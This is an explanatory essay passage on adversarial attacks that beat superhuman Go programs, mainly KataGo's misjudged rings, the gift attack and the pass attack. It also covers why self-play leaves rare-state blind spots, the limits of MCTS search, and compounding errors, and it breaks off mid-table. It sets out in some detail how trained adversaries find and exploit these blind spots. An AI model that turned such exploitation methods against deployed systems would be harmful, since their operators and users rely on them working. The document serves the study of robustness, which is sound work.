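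In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie described what seems to be the same approach in a livestream, as 三言财经 (2026) reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*. Ke said people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. He believed he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo this way, but nobody has tested the attack on that program.

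### KataGo's estimate before and after the decisive move

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. By then, KataGo usually could not save the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured how long before its capture the ring became impossible to save. A Go expert on the team examined 25 lost games in which KataGo had used 1,600 visits per move, and identified its last chance to win each one. The fastest possible capture came an average of 6.4 moves later. In 25 losses with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The capture can take much longer in actual games. In one of Pelrine's wins on the server, the ring could no longer be saved at move 189, but the program resigned only after he had captured it, at move 237.

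The researchers also scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A 50% forecast gives an error of 0.69 whichever side wins, while a 99% forecast for the losing side gives an error of 4.6. In the games KataGo lost, the error stayed high until about 40 or 50 moves before the end. These games often continued long after the capture because the rule against early passing kept KataGo playing, so the timing of this drop does not necessarily mean that KataGo predicted the loss before the capture.

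In some games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swung wildly before it settled on a loss. This happened in one game during a ko, a fight in which the players keep recapturing a single stone and must play elsewhere between captures. The adversary's estimate changed much more slowly and was less confident.

Swings like these are evidence of a faulty estimate even if nobody knows the correct one. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are accurate on average, and it gives a player a 99% chance of winning. If its forecast later falls to 1% in a fraction $q$ of such games, then

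$$0.99 \le 0.01q + 1 \times (1 - q)$$

because the later forecasts must average 99% and none can exceed 100%. So $q$ is at most about 1%. By the same reasoning, a forecast of 1% can return to 99% in only about 1% of cases. An accurate forecaster should therefore go from 99% to 1% and back in at most about one game in 10,000.

KataGo's 99% estimate may be right about the position itself, since correct play would still win until the last chance to save the ring has passed. It may also be accurate for a game against a copy of KataGo. KataGo learned its estimates from games against itself, and a copy that overrates rings would be unlikely to attack one. Against this adversary, the estimate is badly wrong because it doesn't account for the moves KataGo is about to miss.

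The three stages of a collapse therefore look different here from those in AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol. The misjudgement begins when KataGo overrates the ring's safety, perhaps a hundred moves before the error does any harm. KataGo detects the danger at least several moves late, and its last chance to win falls within those moves. Poor recovery is barely visible, since losing the ring leaves KataGo too far behind for any player to come back. AlphaGo may still have had a playable game when its estimated chance of winning fell, and it played its worst moves afterwards.

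Even KataGo's wins are weak evidence that it recognised the danger. The Go expert examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them KataGo had formed a ring or come within one stone of it. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, usually with moves that would also have made sense as a routine way to protect a large lead.

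### Deliberate attacks and accidental surprises

A sceptic could object that the adversary needed about a million games to find this weakness, while an accident involves no such search. The experiments partly support this objection. Random and motionless robots rarely beat the victims except in the penalty shoot-out. Wang and colleagues also tested simple opponents against KataGo. One that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search, but none of these opponents did well once KataGo had four visits per move.

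Large, vulnerable rings are also rare in ordinary games. Wu estimated that they arise in fewer than 0.1% of games and that a notable case occurs in top professional play only once every few years.

The attack still proves that a superhuman program fails badly in some positions, and that an opponent can reach them from an empty board by legal moves. People discovered the weakness without the trained adversary. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled that people first found the problem with rings in about 2020 or 2021. The adversary added a way to exploit it in almost every game.

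The chance of a collapse in an ordinary game is a product:

$$P(\text{collapse}) = P(\text{state arises}) \times P(\text{collapse} \mid \text{state arises})$$

An adversary makes rings arise in nearly every game and makes nearly every ring lead to a loss, so its win rate doesn't show how often either happens in ordinary play. How often a ring leads to a loss also depends on the opponent, who may not attack a vulnerable ring. If rings arose in 0.1% of games and half of them led to a loss, KataGo would lose one game in 2,000 this way, which hardly anyone would notice in its overall record.

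KataGo might also correct an accidental misjudgement sooner than one the adversary exploits, because the adversary's training selected for traps that KataGo would detect too late. Early in that training, KataGo could often still save its stones until just before the capture, and these traps failed when KataGo used search. Successful attacks on the searching version left at least three moves between the decisive mistake and the capture.

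How often the state arises also depends on the players. The figure of less than 0.1% applies to players who are not trying to create rings, but a player who has learned the attack can attempt it in every game.

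## Why learned estimates go wrong in rare states

KataGo had played 57 million games against itself before Wang and colleagues attacked it, and it still lost rings of stones that a near-beginner could have saved. Such an error can survive that much practice because rare positions have almost no effect on the average error that training reduces, and because self-play can give misleading results for the few that do occur.

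### What a rare class adds to the average error

Suppose there are 100 million training positions and one in ten million belongs to a particular class, so the network sees ten examples of it. If the error on a position, or loss, runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one, being completely wrong about all ten adds

$$\frac{10 \times 1}{100{,}000{,}000} = 0.0000001$$

to the average. AlphaGo's value network had an average error of 0.234 on new positions, so a blind spot of this size would change only the seventh decimal place. Improving every other position by one millionth would reduce the average ten times as much as correcting the whole class. If the network lacks the capacity for both, training will favour the ordinary positions.

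A low average therefore guarantees almost nothing about the class. Let $L$ be the average loss over all positions, $p$ the frequency of the class and $L_C$ the average loss within it. Because losses are never negative,

$$L_C \le \frac{L}{p}$$

If a class of positions occurs once in ten million and the average loss over all positions is 0.001, dividing the loss by the frequency gives a limit of 10,000 on the class's average loss. That limit is useless when no loss can exceed 1. The overall average would have to fall below one ten-millionth to limit the class's loss at all. Testing on more positions of the same sort barely helps, since a million new ones would probably include none from the class.

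Most states in a game are rare. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counted how often AlphaZero-style programs visited each state of two small games, Connect Four and Pentago, during training. The counts followed Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. In its simplest form, the thousandth most common state occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. Branching produces much of this pattern, because each move divides the games among more possible positions. In Go, most positions beyond the opening are new to the network, so the frequency of a class of positions matters more than that of any single position.

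Large rings are less rare than the class in the example. Wu estimated that they arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, but even if they arose in only one game in 10,000, KataGo would have had 5,700 games with rings. The explanation is therefore partly a shortage of examples and partly what KataGo could learn from them.

### Why self-play may not correct the error

Suppose correct play would capture a certain ring and win a self-play game, but both copies of the program consider the ring safe. The attacker therefore captures it in only 5% of games, and the ring's owner wins the other 95%. On the scale from −1 to +1, the owner's average result is

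$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$$

A network that predicts 0.90 best fits this data, although the value under correct play is −1. Training on more games of the same kind would not correct the error.

The policy prior has a similar problem because it learns to predict which moves the search will visit most. The search relies on the same value estimates, so if they make the capture look pointless, the search rarely visits it. Training then lowers the capture's prior, and the next search explores it even less.

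*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looked for misleading self-play results in games where the researchers could calculate the correct value of each position. It counted positions in which the player to move was losing under correct play but went on to win. The results support the idea that self-play corrupts its own training data. However, adding a second training signal did not always reduce this count, and the evaluation covered only three training runs and a limited sample of states.

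Self-play can also preserve a network's error even when the search is good enough to detect it. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives a chess example in which the network alone rated a position at 0.004, or almost level. The position was lost, with a search value of −0.82. Ordinary MCTS keeps self-play away from such positions, so the network cannot learn from them. *Search-contempt* proposes a method that steers training games into them.

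Changing where games begin can also widen a program's experience. AlphaZero starts every self-play game from the normal opening position. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), KataGo starts some games after a few random moves from its policy network, or from slightly altered positions from earlier games. Both methods build on KataGo's usual play, which produces positions very different from a large ring of stones under attack.

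Developers can also overlook a program's errors if they judge it by its results against opponents that make the same errors. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that experts considered two leading programs for the board game Awari almost perfect. Researchers then compared the programs with a database of perfect play and found that they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### Silver's 100 positions

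David Silver holds that more trial-and-error learning removes such errors. When a program rates a position as winning and then loses, the loss exposes an error in its estimates, and training on the result helps to correct it. In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver said that the team had started with 100 positions that produced delusions. AlphaZero eventually evaluated all 100 correctly without special training on them. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the delusions disappeared again in roughly the same order.

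This is strong evidence that ordinary self-play can correct many serious errors, and the repeated order makes luck an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence about errors outside the collection. If AlphaZero had still misjudged 3% of all such positions, a random sample of 100 would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the team could collect only delusions that somebody had noticed. Those probably came from games in which the error had consequences, unlike a misjudged ring that nobody attacks, and self-play is best at correcting errors that have consequences.

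Silver also predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AlphaZero with substantially more computing power would beat the earlier version 100–0, and that a still more powerful version would later beat that one by the same score. Such results would show a great increase in strength but would not rule out blind spots. The new version could win all 100 games without facing an attack on a ring, because the old version would be unlikely to attempt one.

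Silver told Fridman that correcting some errors creates others, but that self-improvement still leads to perfect play if the program can represent every state in a big table. Each state has its own entry in such a table, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. The guarantee also requires the program to keep revisiting the states.

A Go network meets neither condition. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, and the 57 million games of about 150 moves in KataGo's training sample contain fewer than $10^{10}$ of them. KataGo must evaluate the others by generalising from that sample. It uses one set of weights for every position, so a correction for one can worsen the estimate for another. Such training can guarantee, at most, a low average error on positions like those in the sample.

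The attacks on KataGo show that a severe blind spot can survive 57 million games of self-play. More training might still remove it, so the attacks do not refute Silver's prediction about the long run.

Other known weaknesses suggest that training alone may take too long to correct such errors. Wang and colleagues describe several that KataGo's developers fixed by hand. One involves ladders, chases in which the attacker threatens a capture on every move and the defender has only one way to escape each time. A ladder can cross the whole board, and a stone on the far side may decide the outcome. Go programs misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move, so KataGo uses a separate hand-written routine to read them. The developers also added many variations of an opening called the flying dagger to its training.

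### Wu's explanation of the ring error

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from a point and its immediate neighbours, and information takes many layers to cross the board. In the online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested how such a network might count a group's liberties, the empty points next to it.

The network could count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If the stones to the east of a stone have three liberties and that stone adds one, the total passed west is four. This method works in a chain with loose ends, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. The network might then count twelve or eighteen liberties for a ring that has six, and rate it as very safe.

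To avoid double counting, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. That takes more of its capacity and is harder to learn, while the simple method works in more than 99.9% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they appear constantly and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

Wu tested part of this explanation by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the enemy group inside it surrounded, the error disappeared. This is good evidence that the closed loop matters, but it does not show how the network counts. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation, which combines local processing with scarce data, but said he had no direct evidence for the counting method.

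KataGo had less data on any particular kind of fight around a ring than on rings overall, because these fights differ in so many ways, as Wu has pointed out. The ring may or may not enclose a safe space, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The number of liberties of every nearby group matters too, as does any ko. Twelve yes-or-no features would give 4,096 combinations. If rings had appeared in 0.1% of KataGo's games, the highest frequency consistent with Wu's estimate, each combination would have occurred in about 14 games on average.

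Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces them all the time. Wu thinks too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. When KataGo's developers began a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games with rings already on the board, its predictions for many of these positions changed dramatically within two months, which suggests that scarcity was part of the problem. Some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

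Rare patterns other than rings also cause errors. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports badly wrong value estimates in a problem where a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return. It, too, suggests that the pattern may be too rare in the training data.

### The gift attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found a different kind of blind spot. They trained an adversary against a December 2023 version of KataGo that had already been trained on rings. The adversary won 91% of games against it at 512 visits per move, although they estimate that KataGo needs only 64 to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

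The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of KataGo's stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but the superko rule forbids it. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that blocking this capture brings one of its dead groups back to life, which is a severe loss for KataGo.

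Lack of information does not explain the mistake, because KataGo trained with superko rules and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Wu examined the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions for these positions were the same whichever superko rule applied.

Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from similar shapes that occur fairly often in normal games. In those games, the moves usually come in a different order and the superko rule has no effect, so the shape is harmless. The network makes the opposite error with rings, where it applies too little of what it has learned about ordinary groups to an unusual shape.

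More examples of the shape might not help. If the rule mattered in one case out of 10,000, a network that never applied it would still be right 99.99% of the time on a test made up entirely of that shape. A useful test would have to include the exceptions.

### Comparing rings with broken rings

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the ring error inside KataGo's network. They compared its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, on pairs of almost identical positions. One position in each pair contained a complete ring. In the other, the researchers had broken the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone by a single point. These edits did not change which player was ahead, the best move or the safety of any group.

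The activations were similar in the earlier layers, but at layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly at almost every point on the board. The same channels stood out in a hand-built position and in one from a real game. They also stood out, though less strongly, when the ring was safe. As a check, the researchers made a similar small change to a ring that was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

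The comparison supports Wu's claim that the network reacts to the loop itself, since so little else changed. But the channels may only be passing on an error from an earlier layer, so the comparison does not show where the error originates. One way to find out would be to alter those channels directly and see whether the value estimate improves.

Wang and colleagues also compared the activations of nine successive versions of the network on a ring position, which bears on Silver's argument. Ordinary training changed the activations only slightly between versions. The last two versions had also trained on rings, and their activations differed much more, particularly after layer 21. Ordinary self-play over this period therefore did little to change how the network processed rings.

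### A Go program without convolutions

If passing information between neighbours causes the problem, a network that works differently might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues built one with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better on rings.

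The new program played at about the level of the best humans when it used 32,768 visits per move. According to *Vision transformer*, the researchers' page of game records, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the flying dagger. KataGo's developers had added that opening to KataGo's training by hand, but the new program had not received that extra training.

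The new program was also vulnerable to attacks on rings. The adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 visits, without further training. After more training against the new program, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the new program with the approach he had used against KataGo. The program misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards.

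The experiment rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. But they did not train a comparison program without self-play, so the cause could also be something deep networks have in common.

The new program also had much less training than the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. It trained for 563 days on a single V100 processor, about 3% as much computing. The adversary that beat it in 78% of games had used more than four times as much computing as the program. Tseng and colleagues therefore leave open whether a much deeper transformer would learn to judge rings correctly. They also cite a network combining convolutions with a transformer, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but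 still made mistakes.

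## What search corrects and what it misses

KataGo's network misjudges rings, but KataGo normally searches before it moves, and its estimates of later positions can correct a wrong estimate of the current one.

Search can correct a bad move by finding its refutation, the reply or series of replies that exposes the mistake. The refutation has to be short enough for the search to reach its end, and the search has to spend visits on it rather than on other replies. The program must also judge the final position correctly, either because the network evaluates it accurately or because the game is over and the rules determine the result.

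The pass attack on KataGo met all of these conditions. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary could refute this with a single move, its own pass, which ended the game. When a game ends, the search uses the real score instead of the network's estimate. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly. It won 88% of its games when KataGo used 8 visits per move, but only 8% when KataGo used 16.

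### Replies that the search neglects

A refutation can't help if the search never tries it, and the selection rule gives only a small bonus to a reply with a low policy prior.

An untried move has no average value yet, so the search needs a provisional one. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo and Leela Zero take the average value of the position before the move and subtract a penalty, which grows as the search covers more of the moves the network prefers. Suppose that this puts the refutation 0.2 below the favoured reply on the scale from −1 to +1, a difference of 10 percentage points in the chance of winning. Let the refutation's prior be 0.0001 and the constant $c$ be 1.5. The search first tries the refutation when its bonus makes up the difference:

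$$1.5 \times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{N} > 0.2$$

This requires $\sqrt{N}$ to exceed 1,333, so the search first tries the refutation after about 1.8 million visits to that position. If only a tenth of the search passes through the position, the whole search needs about 18 million visits.

The calculation assumes that the favoured reply keeps the same average value, that no third reply competes for visits, and that the search adds no random exploration. It also ignores the favoured reply's own bonus, which by then is only about 0.001. The wait depends on the square of the prior and of the gap in value:

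| Prior of the refutation | Visits before the first try, gap of 0.1 | Visits before the first try, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44 | 178 |
| 0.001 | 4,444 | 17,778 |
| 0.0001 | 444,444 | 1,777,778 |

One visit may not be enough to reveal a strong reply, because it evaluates only the position right after that reply. If the network misjudges that position too, the move's average stays low while its bonus halves. With the gap still at 0.2, the search makes its second visit to the move after 7.1 million visits to the position before the reply, and its tenth after 178 million. A refutation that needs several accurate moves could therefore stay hidden long after the search first tries it. A low prior for one of White's follow-ups could have delayed AlphaGo in this way at move 79.

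Programs can shorten the wait by exploring more. The KataGo settings that Tseng and colleagues list include a term that raises $c$ as visits accumulate. Tripling $c$ would cut the wait ninefold, to about 200,000 visits. However, the search would also spend more visits on the many unlikely moves that are bad.

### Traps

Trying every move does not solve the problem either. UCT, an older selection rule for MCTS, has no policy prior and tries each move once before it tries any move twice. Its score is

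$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(a)}}$$

with the same symbols as before. UCT greatly improved Go programs in the 2000s, but attempts to repeat its success in chess failed.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) attributes much of the difference to traps. A player falls into a trap by making a move that gives the opponent a short, forced win. In a soft trap, the opponent can force a large advantage instead. The researchers searched each position in 50 complete games between chess grandmasters twice, once looking two half-moves ahead and once looking eight. In 52% of the games, the two searches disagreed significantly at least once about the value of the best move.

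In one example, Black starts in check. With a search two half-moves deep, Black moves the king to the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook, and even with the best defence Black must give up a queen and a rook for White's queen. With a search eight half-moves deep, Black avoids this by advancing a pawn to block White's pawn.

A search that looks at every line to a fixed depth cannot miss a trap within that depth. UCT can, because it averages. Imagine that a move looks worth +0.8 and that every reply except one seems to confirm this. The exception leads to a certain loss, worth −1. If $f$ is the share of the move's visits that went to the losing line, its average value is

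$$0.8(1 - f) - f = 0.8 - 1.8f$$

Another move is worth +0.5. The bad move has the higher average until a sixth of its visits have gone to the losing line. If the search discovers that line only after 10,000 visits to the bad move, it needs another 2,000 visits, all to that line, before the averages are equal. The bad move then has 12,000 visits, and a program that plays its most visited move will still choose it unless the search continues long enough for the better move to get more visits.

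More decision points make this worse. Ramanujan and colleagues built artificial game trees with a hidden winning strategy and found that the time UCT needed to settle on it grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. A poor choice early in the search took especially long to undo. The search also keeps switching between the opponent's replies to look for a better one, so it cannot settle on a single line as it could with only one player.

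Replacing UCT's random playouts with a better way to evaluate positions, the scoring function of the conventional program GNU Chess, made UCT far stronger. Yet with 50,000 visits it only matched an ordinary search that used the same function and looked two half-moves ahead.

The experiments on traps in MCTS predate AlphaZero, whose chess results suggest that MCTS can avoid most traps if the network evaluates the position as dangerous or gives the refutation a reasonable prior. Otherwise, averaging evaluations across simulations remains a weakness.

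### A very long wait for the right answer

UCT is guaranteed to find the best move eventually, but Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, showed that this guarantee can be of little practical use. In their example, the search faces a chain of $D$ choices, and at each one it can either stop and collect a reward or continue. With 20 choices, the reward for stopping is 0.95 at the first choice, 0.90 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last, while the reward for continuing at every choice is 1.

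Until the search reaches the end, every attempt to continue returns less than stopping immediately would have. This keeps the average return from continuing low, so the search is less likely to go further. Coquelin and Munos call UCT too optimistic because it relies on these averages too early and explores too little to correct them.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They gave both options a prior of one half. When the search first reaches the end of the chain, let $m_d$ be the number of times it has visited the point reached by continuing $d$ times. Then

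$$m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{kD}\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the exploration constant multiplied by the prior. With $k = 2$ and $D = 20$, a million visits at one point imply at least 625 million at the point before it. The requirement is roughly squared at every step back towards the root, and the total for the whole chain exceeds $10^{200}$ visits. A systematic search of every sequence of 20 two-way choices would need about a million.

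Safer rules exist, but they lose much of what makes MCTS useful. One of Coquelin and Munos's alternatives explores more near the root and limits how badly the search can do in the worst case. But it divides its visits almost equally between the first two options for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even if every ending on one side has a reward of 0 and every ending on the other has a reward of 1.

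The chain was designed to be difficult for search, and there is no evidence that Go positions often resemble it. But it shows that even a large number of visits is not guaranteed to correct every error.

### When more search makes decisions worse

In the chain, extra search does not help for a very long time, but in some games searching deeper leads to worse moves. Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl discovered this effect, known as lookahead pathology, in artificial games in the early 1980s. They studied minimax, the conventional method, which looks ahead to a fixed depth, estimates the value of the positions there, and assumes that both players choose the best move according to those estimates.

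Looking ahead can multiply errors. Suppose a game has two moves in every position, and a player who is winning always has exactly one move that keeps the win. A program estimates whether a position is won or lost, and each estimate has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If the program instead estimates the positions two half-moves ahead and works backwards, it misjudges the current position about 17% of the time. For example, a player in a lost position has two losing moves, and misjudging either one makes the position look winning.

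Real games rarely behave like this because neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player with an extra queen usually still has it two moves later. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises later work by Nau and others on when the effect occurs. They found it strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and estimates that take only a few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in parts of chess and in some versions of the board game kalah.

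Nguyen and Ramanujan then asked whether MCTS could suffer from the same problem. They built artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move keeps the position lost. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move always keeps the win, and each of the others gives up the win with a probability called the critical rate. No move is a mistake when the critical rate is 0, and every winning position has only one correct move when it is 1.

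They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, most of them 50 half-moves deep, and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 visits. To make the estimates realistic, they drew them from Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions. A setting counted as pathological if UCT found a correct first move less often with a larger budget than with 10 visits.

The critical rate had the most influence on whether extra search made UCT's decisions worse. At a rate of 1, extra search made them worse for every exploration constant, number of moves per position and type of estimate tested. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a lot of exploration. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

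Averaging can cause the problem even when every estimate is perfect. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, a search that spreads its visits evenly sees the following shares of winning positions after a correct and a wrong first move:

| Half-moves after the first move | After the correct move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
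| 7 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The difference between the moves shrinks to a quarter of its size with every two half-moves. A small search mostly averages shallow positions, where the moves look very different, but a larger search adds huge numbers of deeper positions that barely distinguish them. Minimax would avoid this problem because it assumes best play instead of averaging.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT must fail in this way if the exploration constant is large enough. The constant in their proof is more than 200,000 for a search of 10,000 visits, while Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 in chess, so the proof has little bearing on practical programs. The experiments are stronger evidence, because the effect appeared at much lower constants. Both players also had the same chances in the games tested, and no single good ending lay behind many bad ones, unlike in Coquelin and Munos's chain.

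Deep Stockfish searches of tens of thousands of chess positions gave an estimated critical rate above 0.9 in 40–50% of them, which suggests that such unforgiving positions also occur in a real game. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. But a chess program doesn't face a critical rate near 1 on every move of every line, as UCT did in the artificial games. A good policy prior also keeps the search from spreading its visits evenly.

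Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's playing strength rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of visits, so more search helps on average. Lookahead pathology could still affect individual positions without showing up in that average, though neither study tested this.

### The highest of many noisy estimates

Any program that picks the move with the best estimate also tends to pick one with a favourable error. Consider ten moves that are all worth exactly 0.50, with estimates whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the best-looking move appears to be worth

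$$0.50 + 1.54 \times 0.05 \approx 0.58$$

With 100 equal moves, the move with the highest estimate would appear to be worth about 0.63. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest is too high on average.

Choosing the move with the highest estimate does no harm when the moves are equally good, though it makes the program overconfident. It does harm when a bad move is greatly overestimated. Search sometimes corrects this error. It spends most of its visits on the move that looks best, and these visits add estimates of new positions. If the errors in these estimates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 100 estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.005, and the bad move no longer looks best.

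A blind spot produces correlated errors. If a move is really worth 0.40 but the network overrates every position the search reaches from it by 0.30, the search values the move at 0.70 whether it has made one visit or a million. It will rank the move above a sound one worth 0.60 until some line reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly. In KataGo's case, that line may have to continue until the ring is captured.

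### How much search protects KataGo

The attacks on KataGo make it possible to measure how much protection search provides. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the adversary that captures rings used 600 visits per move throughout and had the following success against KataGo without the rule against early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
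| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Search helped, since the fall from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, because each row comes from only 50 games. These rows may also slightly understate the value of search. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran many parts of each search in parallel, which tends to make KataGo weaker for a given number of visits.

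Extra search helps KataGo much more against ordinary opponents than against the adversary. Wang and colleagues estimated from the ratings of an earlier KataGo network that a 50-fold increase in search, from 1,600 visits to 80,000, adds about 834 Elo points. With that advantage, the version with more search would beat the other in about 99% of games. Against the adversary, a roughly 2,400-fold increase raised KataGo's win rate from 3% to 28%.

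Tseng and colleagues compared these two effects for later versions of KataGo that had trained on rings, and for their own program built on a vision transformer. They played each program against a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search, then against the adversaries. The programs needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat the copies.

Other attacks weakened much faster as KataGo searched more. The gift attack succeeded when KataGo used 512 visits, but the attack's win rate fell sharply with more visits. Tseng and colleagues saw the same pattern in some new attacks on rings. In the table, "hardened KataGo" is a version they trained against a series of adversaries.

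| Attack | Program attacked | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with a nearly fixed shape inside | KataGo, December 2023 | — | 65% | 27% |
| Large, oblong ring | KataGo, May 2024 | — | 75% | 56% |
| Ring with a very small group inside | Hardened KataGo | — | 59% | 42% |
| Ring, with many attacking stones one move from capture | Hardened KataGo | 81% | 4% | — |
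| Ring, after several opening passes | Hardened KataGo | 91% | 5% | — |

The adversaries that did well at 512 visits did not win only by searching more than their victims. The gift adversary and the two in the last rows still won between 55% and 91% of their games after Tseng and colleagues cut these adversaries' search from 600 visits to 64.

The length of the refutation probably explains part of the difference. In the attack with many stones one move from capture, the program makes its fatal mistake by connecting two of its groups, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. A somewhat larger search is very unlikely to miss that capture. In the original ring attack, the capture comes several moves after KataGo's last chance to win, so the search has to follow a longer line through positions the network misjudges.

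Tseng and colleagues suggest a different cause, the way the adversaries were trained. In the new training, the gift adversary and those in the table played against programs that used at most 1,024 visits. Some of the adversaries whose attacks survived deeper search had started from an older adversary that could already beat a program using many visits, while the gift adversary had started from one that could not. But the adversary that opens with several passes also started from a strong one, and its attack failed at 4,096 visits. The length of the refutation and the adversary's starting point may both matter.

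Extra search therefore prevents some errors with little computation but is impractical against others. Sixteen visits per move nearly stopped the pass attack, but with ten million, KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attack. At that level, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits in its games against professionals. If the adversary's odds of winning kept falling at the rate they did between 4,096 and ten million visits, KataGo would need about 160 million visits per move, or more than 16 hours, to win half its games. This estimate is crude because it uses only two data points.

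A program could avoid most of this extra computation by searching deeply only in dangerous positions, but it would have to recognise them. KataGo usually still gives itself a high chance of winning while the adversary is surrounding its ring, so a rule that triggers extra search when the outcome looks uncertain would usually miss these positions.

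## How one mistake leads to more mistakes

When KataGo misses a threat to its ring of stones, it plays elsewhere, and its next search starts from a position in which the capture is one move closer. Any system that acts over many steps has this feedback loop, because its actions, including its mistakes, affect the situations it faces next. A program that labels photographs has no such loop, because a wrong label does not affect the next photograph.

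Compounding errors do the most harm when one leads the system to a state that was rare in training. The system is more likely to make another error there, which may lead to an even rarer state. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, describes how small errors build up this way until "the agent is soon doing nonsense".

### Error rate and recovery time

The effect is easiest to analyse in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. A driving program, for example, might learn from recordings of a careful driver who nearly always keeps the car in the middle of the lane. If the program steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge, and the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back from there.

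Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a task lasts $T$ steps, that each bad step costs 1, and that the program departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. In the worst case, the program never finds its way back, so every step from its first error onwards is bad. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils $T-t+1$ steps. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out, the expected number of bad steps is then

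$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

None of these probabilities exceeds $\epsilon$, and the numbers of spoiled steps add up to $T(T+1)/2$. The total is therefore at most $\epsilon T^2$.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the sum is about 368 bad steps. With the same error rate and 100 steps, it is about 4.9, so a task ten times as long has about 75 times as many bad steps.

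If the program instead repairs each error within five steps, the number of steps lost to errors grows only in proportion to $\epsilon T$. In 1,000 steps, it makes about one error and loses about five steps to it. The table compares other combinations, on the assumption that every error lasts equally long unless the run ends first.

| Error rate per step | How long each error lasts | Expected bad steps in 1,000 |
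|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Rest of the run | 368 |
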